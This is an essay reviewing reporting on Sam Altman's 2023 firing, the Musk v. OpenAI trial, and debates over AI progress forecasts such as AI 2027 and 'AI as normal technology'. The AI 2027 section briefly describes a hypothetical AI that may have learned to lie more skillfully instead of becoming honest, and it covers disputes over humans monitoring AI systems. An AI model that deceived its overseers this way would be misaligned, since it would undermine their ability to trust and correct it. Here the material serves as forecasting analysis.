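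McCauley supplied the most specific support in 2026, when jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI watched her recorded testimony. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, Altman had lied to another director about whether McCauley intended to remove Toner. That closely matches what Duhigg's source described, and it comes from a named person who knew her own intentions and testified under penalty of perjury.

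The later testimony may not come from a second source, though. Only a handful of people knew what the directors had said to each other, and Duhigg's informant could have been McCauley or Toner. If so, the same person later repeated the claim under her own name. That still makes the claim more credible, but less so than a new witness would.

In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever called Toner's paper a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her removal with Altman and had at one point supported it, so Altman had some real backing on the board. Altman could have truthfully told one director that Sutskever agreed with him and falsely told another that McCauley did.

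### The new board's reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. In The Economist in 2024, they wrote that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They also cited a review they had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances.

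This is a good answer to people who thought a frightening invention had caused the firing, but not to Toner, who had rejected that theory herself and blamed Altman's dishonesty. A finding that safety fears did not drive the decision does not show that Altman told the directors the truth. His good behaviour towards Taylor and Summers in 2024 is also weak evidence of how he had treated their predecessors.

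The two sides mostly agree about the facts of one of Toner's examples. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. According to court filings reported by GeekWire in January 2026, Altman said the board had discussed a chat product for months but conceded that he probably hadn't emailed the board about the release. McCauley called the lapse "extremely concerning". Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

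### What Microsoft did

The same filings also cover Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI, the main subject of Duhigg's article. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents and found that Microsoft was hesitant at first. In 2018 Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated the company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for AI. A year later Scott was alarmed by Google's lead, and Microsoft invested $1 billion, although its co-founder Bill Gates wanted it to build its own AI instead.

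Microsoft had almost no warning of the firing. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, learned of the plan the night before. She called Scott and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote that she sounded as if a truck had run her over.

Microsoft recovered quickly. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them on Monday morning. Altman and his staff could have moved there, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion. The plan gave OpenAI's employees a credible place to go, which made their threat to leave much stronger.

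Microsoft also had a say in who would oversee Altman next, though it held no seat on the board. On the Tuesday, Altman asked Nadella and Scott about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one, and Scott answered "strong strong no" to another. GeekWire described this as close to a "shadow veto". But Taylor and Summers do not appear to have been Microsoft's choices. Altman accepted Summers even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued that he was "too risky" because he was so unpredictable. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, testified that he had no reason to doubt either man's independence. Musk's lawyers chose these exhibits to support his case, so messages that would make Microsoft or Altman look better may be missing.

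### The 2026 investigation

In April 2026 the magazine returned to the subject with "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", by Ronan Farrow and Marantz. Farrow said they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also read previously unpublished internal memos, including about 70 pages that Sutskever compiled before Altman's firing.

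The writers acknowledge that the documents contain no smoking gun, but the documents do record many smaller incidents, each of which Altman's colleagues might have dismissed. In late 2022, for example, Altman allegedly told the board that a safety panel had approved features of an upcoming model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial features.

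In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it got between 1% and 2%. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The 1% to 2% figure is a better claim than the one about the plot against Toner, because four people gave it and the company's own usage records could disprove it.

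The investigation also weakened the reply from Taylor and Summers. WilmerHale's review resulted in spoken briefings but no written report. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Outsiders can't check the review without a written report, and some directors told the magazine that doubts about it might require another investigation.

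Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to protect OpenAI's promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any responsible group that got close to human-level AI first. He told the magazine that in 2019 he found that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block mergers. When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud, then made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this. An internal OpenAI memo among GeekWire's documents lists mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval, so Amodei was right about the contract, but the memo doesn't show what Altman said about it.

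Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, thought the investigation was mostly fair and consistent with his own reporting, but that some passages were framed to make Altman look suspicious. He also took Altman's side in the long-disputed break with Musk. The article's most embarrassing moment came when an OpenAI representative, asked about "existential safety", said it was "not, like, a thing", but an OpenAI employee Mowshowitz quoted pointed out that the company still has a large alignment team.

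### Testimony and second-hand knowledge

Witnesses addressed many of these claims under oath when Musk's lawsuit went to trial in spring 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony that portrayed him as dishonest.

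After three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on his complaint that OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to ARY News' *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*. Because the jury did not have to decide whom to believe, neither Altman nor his accusers can fairly claim that the verdict vindicates them on the question of Altman's honesty.

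The lawyers' questions did reveal where some of the accusations came from. Sutskever opened his memo to the directors by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also wrote that Altman had lost an earlier job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

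Such a memo gives a reporter strong evidence of what Sutskever believed and told the board, but much weaker evidence of what happened at Y Combinator. Many of its seventy pages may rely on the same person, which would make the evidence weaker than the memo's length suggests.

The memo accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether a new model needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted that he knew this only through her, but in 2026 she supported the claim in testimony about what appears to be the same episode. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, reported that Altman had told Murati the legal team had cleared the model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. She also accused him of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

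Duhigg's anonymous source gave readers a lead that was probably right, months before anyone would confirm it on the record. But readers could not tell whether the source had been present or wanted revenge for losing a board seat. Even very thorough reporting has this problem when it describes what people were thinking. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal wrote what Mowshowitz considered the most complete account of the firing, and Sutskever went over two of its sentences in his deposition. He had not spoken to Hagey and did not know who had. Sutskever confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that would let him replace Altman. Hagey had also written that Sutskever expected OpenAI's employees to cheer, but he said he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

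## Explaining the systems and judging how far they will go

Cal Newport and James Somers both tried to explain to the magazine's readers what goes on inside a chatbot. Newport wrote "What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?" in April 2023. That July, in a talk at his old college, Dartmouth (2023), he drew on his New Yorker reporting to separate the effects of AI worth worrying about from the hype. In October 2024 he wrote about what kind of writer ChatGPT is. Somers's first essay, in the AI issue of November 2023, was about the future of programmers like him. He turned to the machine itself in "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", published in November 2025.

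Understanding how an AI system works isn't enough to predict how much better it will get. The magazine's columnists took up that question in 2025, and events in 2026 have already tested some of their answers.

### Thinking without an inner life

Somers defines thinking as using a "compressed model of the world" to predict what will happen, a definition he borrows partly from Eric Baum's 2003 book *What Is Thought?* Newport recounts in *When it Comes to AI* that Somers talked to researchers who study how language models work and concluded that next-word prediction looks a lot like this. Somers doesn't believe ChatGPT has an inner life, but "it seems to know what it's talking about", and he counts that as a kind of thinking. He suspects that people overlook it because they picture thought as a conscious stream of words or memories.

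Ted Chiang had used compression to argue the opposite of Somers, that chatbots only seem to understand. The research on compression supports Somers, but his definition is too broad. It would include the audio format FLAC, which predicts each moment of a recording from the moments before it, and nobody supposes that FLAC thinks. The important measures are probably how much of the world a model covers and how many unfamiliar problems it can help to solve, and a chatbot does well on both.

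Newport admired the essay and warned readers against going further. He wrote that once developers have trained a language model, the same unchanging network produces every word. It can't learn from a conversation, run little experiments or want anything to happen, and nothing goes on inside it between questions. He concluded that it certainly can't be conscious.

Newport concludes too much from the fixed weights. A chess program can plan even though its code is fixed. A language model's computation also changes at every step, because it processes all the text so far, including its own notes. One reader replied to Newport that developers already run such models in a loop, where the model acts, receives the result and acts again. That is close to running small experiments, whether or not anything in the machine wants the outcome. Developers could also choose to let the weights change.

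### AI 2027

The idea of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better ones, goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Matthew Hutson wrote about it for the magazine in 2023, in "Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?"

In spring 2025 Joshua Rothman argued in "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" that people outside the industry should have a say in what AI does. On WNYC Studios' broadcast he compared AI to the smartphone. Schools were only then discussing phone bans, long after phones had changed children's lives, and he wanted parents and teachers to speak up sooner about AI. He worried about computers that set prison sentences or decide who qualifies for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes. His advice helps only if there is time to act on it. In May, "Two Paths for A.I." compared two forecasts from that April that disagree about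 whether there is.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. It expresses the speedup as a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on better training methods in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any person, and it runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding is just one part of research and the system is still weaker at deciding which experiments are worth running. By the end of 2027 AI surpasses people at everything.

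The danger is that OpenBrain can't look inside its systems to check whether training has given them the goals and principles it wrote down for them. When one system stops fabricating data, the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Chinese spies have meanwhile stolen an earlier model, so OpenBrain has a rival close behind and a strong reason not to slow down. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

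The authors later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were later, though many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true in full. If it depends on ten independent developments, each 90% likely, there is only a 35% chance that all ten happen. A reader can therefore doubt the stolen model or the date and still take the loop seriously.

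### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the argument of their April essay. Developers have to build a capable model and then turn it into a product that works. People have to learn to use it, and organizations and laws have to change around it. Each step can only happen so fast. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. A model can't fix that by making itself more capable, and for the same reason Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

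They are also calmer about safety. They think people can keep AI under control through limits outside the system, even if nobody solves alignment. Kapoor and Lifland debated this in May 2025, and dkalish summarized the exchange in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. Kapoor expected people to have a lasting role in monitoring AI systems and checking their work. Lifland expected the role to be brief, because AI would soon be better at monitoring too.

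The argument about speed limits is convincing for hospitals and airports. It is weaker for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research the day training ends, without having to persuade a regulator or customer. The loop in *AI 2027* runs inside such a company. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody can build human-level AI in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. So the disagreement is largely about how much AI research an AI can do without learning from use outside the company.

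Their view is hard to test. They told readers that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day would be a reason to accept or reject it, since they expect slow effects even from fast-improving models. But they conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* noted that Narayanan would change his assessment considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

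### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do virtually everything top humans can, and that if such AI arrived within the next decade, nothing would be normal. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

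They also thought AI might match experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already moved their dates back. Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top humans went from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

One of their shared predictions already looks too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. A year after they made that prediction, Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. It had some human guidance, so the discovery wasn't fully independent, but 2029 is still more than two years away.

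### Newport's case for a plateau

Newport's August 2025 column, "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?", starts from the disappointment with GPT-5 that Narayanan and Kapoor set aside. People had expected GPT-5 to improve on its predecessor as much as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had improved on theirs. It was better at some things and worse at others, and within days more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back an older model. The AI critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming".

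In his post about the column, Newport explained why the problem went beyond one weak product. Some time after GPT-4, companies found that pretraining ever larger models brought diminishing returns. From about autumn 2024 they relied on post-training instead, which produced a series of models with higher scores on particular tests. Marcus told him that few companies found the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024. Newport concluded that post-training could somewhat improve products but could not produce the large leaps that the companies' chief executives were promising.

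He went further in the interview carried by NSPR, saying that making models larger had stopped working "across the board". He said people worried about the next five years should take that as good news, but that it was nearly a crisis for the companies, which had to earn back hundreds of billions of dollars spent on models that were no longer improving as promised.

A reader objected under Newport's post that a plateau in language models would not be a plateau in AI. Human brains can do many things that language models can't, so some kind of machine presumably could too. The title of Newport's column refers to AI as a whole, but his evidence was about one method.

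### The plateau against the evidence of 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that bear on Newport's account. Its chief scientist released the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that AI companies would use this measure to agree on common safety limits. Loss is the average penalty a model incurs when it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case some of OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Newport was right about the stall, at least at OpenAI, and right that the company had moved to post-training.

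The stall ended about six months after his column. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

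The steep line may show OpenAI catching up, in which case it could soon flatten. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks the company failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. There are also few test data, as Mowshowitz notes, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of AI ability show no matching break. The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI as a whole is improving. But catching up would still count against Newport's argument, because it would mean that OpenAI's trouble with larger models was temporary.

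Newport's view of post-training has held up less well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Both models were out before Newport's column, so post-training had already made OpenAI's models considerably more capable when he wrote it.

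Other measures support this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when companies began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. METR tracks the "time horizon" of models, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. According to the post *METR Time Horizons*, the time horizon used to double every seven months (growing about 3.3 times a year), but for recent models it was doubling about every three and a half months (growing tenfold a year).

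Epoch AI found one exception, a set of programming puzzles where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress on these puzzles did not accelerate, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for those conditions. This fits Newport's claim that post-training improves models mainly at the tasks they are trained on, though companies can train them on a great many tasks.

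Marcus had said that better test scores weren't making models more useful, so paid work is a fairer test of Newport's conclusion than puzzles. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, two months after Newport's column, the best system managed 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Its work still fell short on nearly six projects in ten, but performance on the index did not plateau over those thirteen months.

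Proving the Riemann hypothesis is a narrower test, since a computer can check a proof but not most office work. The proof was also a surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in about 2035. He argued that the same methods should make AI good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

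### Slower effects at work

Newport's view of AI in offices was better supported. In the summer of 2025, he was not surprised by an MIT report that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI were failing. He said the models were too unreliable to be given control of other software, outside a few narrow uses.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a large gap of this kind inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* were 111 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and clear criteria for success, and real work often lacks both. Narayanan and Kapoor had said much the same about benchmarks. Naam's finding is some of the best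 evidence for their side, because AI should spread most easily inside the companies that build it.

The largest claim about jobs is still unresolved. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI might eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years, so his forecast runs to 2030. Newport called such scenarios unrealistic because the technology wasn't good enough and had no way of becoming so. The Remote Labor Index has weakened that argument. Newport may still be right about unemployment if employers are slow to change or people move to other work.

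### Newport in 2026

Newport has since turned from the models to the companies. In a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, he accused them of "doom trolling", or warning of disaster while building the thing they warn about. He argued that if they believe the warnings, they must stop work and lobby to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people for profit. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026) quotes the essay at length.

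He gives too little weight to the possibility that a company believes the danger is real, expects less careful rivals to go ahead anyway, and thinks it can reduce the risk by staying in front. Anthropic says roughly this. This belief is convenient for an AI company and may be false, but someone who holds it is neither a hypocrite nor a cynic.

By September, Newport was arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is a "trope" left over from the 1960s. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and blames reckless experiments at OpenAI for that summer's hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He now wants outsiders to intervene, and insists that AI is much more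 than language models, the same distinction his reader had drawn a year earlier.

He may be right that superintelligence is many inventions away, but self-improvement is no longer only a trope. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speed-up but had no decisive evidence, and the estimate is uncertain. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain's research runs at one and a half times its normal speed in early 2026 and at about twice by the end of the year. Their figures are for progress in training methods, while METR's is for test scores, so the match may be partly luck.
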